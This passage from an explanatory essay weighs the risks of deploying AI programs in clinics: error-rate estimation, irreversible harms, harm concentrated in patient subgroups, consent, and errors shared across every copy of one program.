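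The clinic also has to estimate the program's error rate, e. By the rule of three, 1,000 cases without an error would show that the rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. But a program that errs in 0.1 per cent of cases has only a 37 per cent chance of making no errors in 1,000 cases, so a clinic that required this would usually reject such a program, even though it is worth having. With a longer trial, the clinic could allow a few errors and still be confident that the rate was below break-even.

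### Harms that are hard to put in the sum

**Irreversible harm.** Giving an error a weight of 20 treats it as equivalent to 20 delays. This may be reasonable if the error is a wasted appointment, but many people would say that no number of delays is equivalent to a death. Suppose the program could also, very rarely, cause a failure as bad as 1 million delays. If the yearly chance of that were more than about 1 in 3,600, it would wipe out the saving of 280. No trial of ordinary size could rule out such a chance, so the decision would rest on a number that nobody had measured. That is a reason to limit what the program can do until its worst possible failure is tolerable, and not to deploy it if nobody can limit it enough.

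The restricted program spares 420 people a delay and harms seven, most of whom would otherwise have been fine. The harm may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose five of the seven are among 350 patients with kidney disease. The error rate for that group is 1.4 per cent, almost five times the break-even rate, although the program is well worth using for patients as a whole. If the clinic excludes the group, 21 of its members will suffer delays again, but five will avoid an error, and the total loss falls from 320 to 241. In this case the fairer policy also reduces the total loss, but the clinic will discover this only if it counts errors separately for each group. Where the two aims conflict, the clinic can't use arithmetic to decide how much harm to a few people is acceptable for the sake of the rest. The company that sells a program may also gain from every sale while patients bear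 most of the losses, which gives it a reason to underestimate the harm an error does.

**Consent.** Patients in the Utah pilot choose to ask an AI for a renewal, and those in the second Penda trial agreed in writing to take part. The woman who died in Tempe had not agreed to Uber's tests. Consent can justify exposing a person to a risk that would be wrong to impose without it, but only if the person understands the risk and has a real alternative. Someone with no doctor is less able to refuse an AI than someone with a good doctor. Pedestrians can't each consent to every car, so public authorities have to decide for them. This makes it more important that companies publish their failures, because otherwise the public can't judge those decisions.

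Every copy of a program shares the same errors. Seven errors a year by seven different doctors are usually unrelated, but seven by one program may have a single cause and occur on the same day, in numbers that a hospital can't cope with. The worst day is therefore much worse, even though the average loss is the same. Shared errors also weaken second opinions. If two doctors each miss 10 per cent of cancers independently, they both miss only 1 per cent, whereas two copies of a program that misses 10 per cent would miss the same ones when given the same images. A health service that adopts one program everywhere therefore takes a risk that doesn't show up in any single clinic's figures. It can reduce that risk by using different programs in different regions, or by introducing updates in one region first, though it gives up some of the savings of having a single system.
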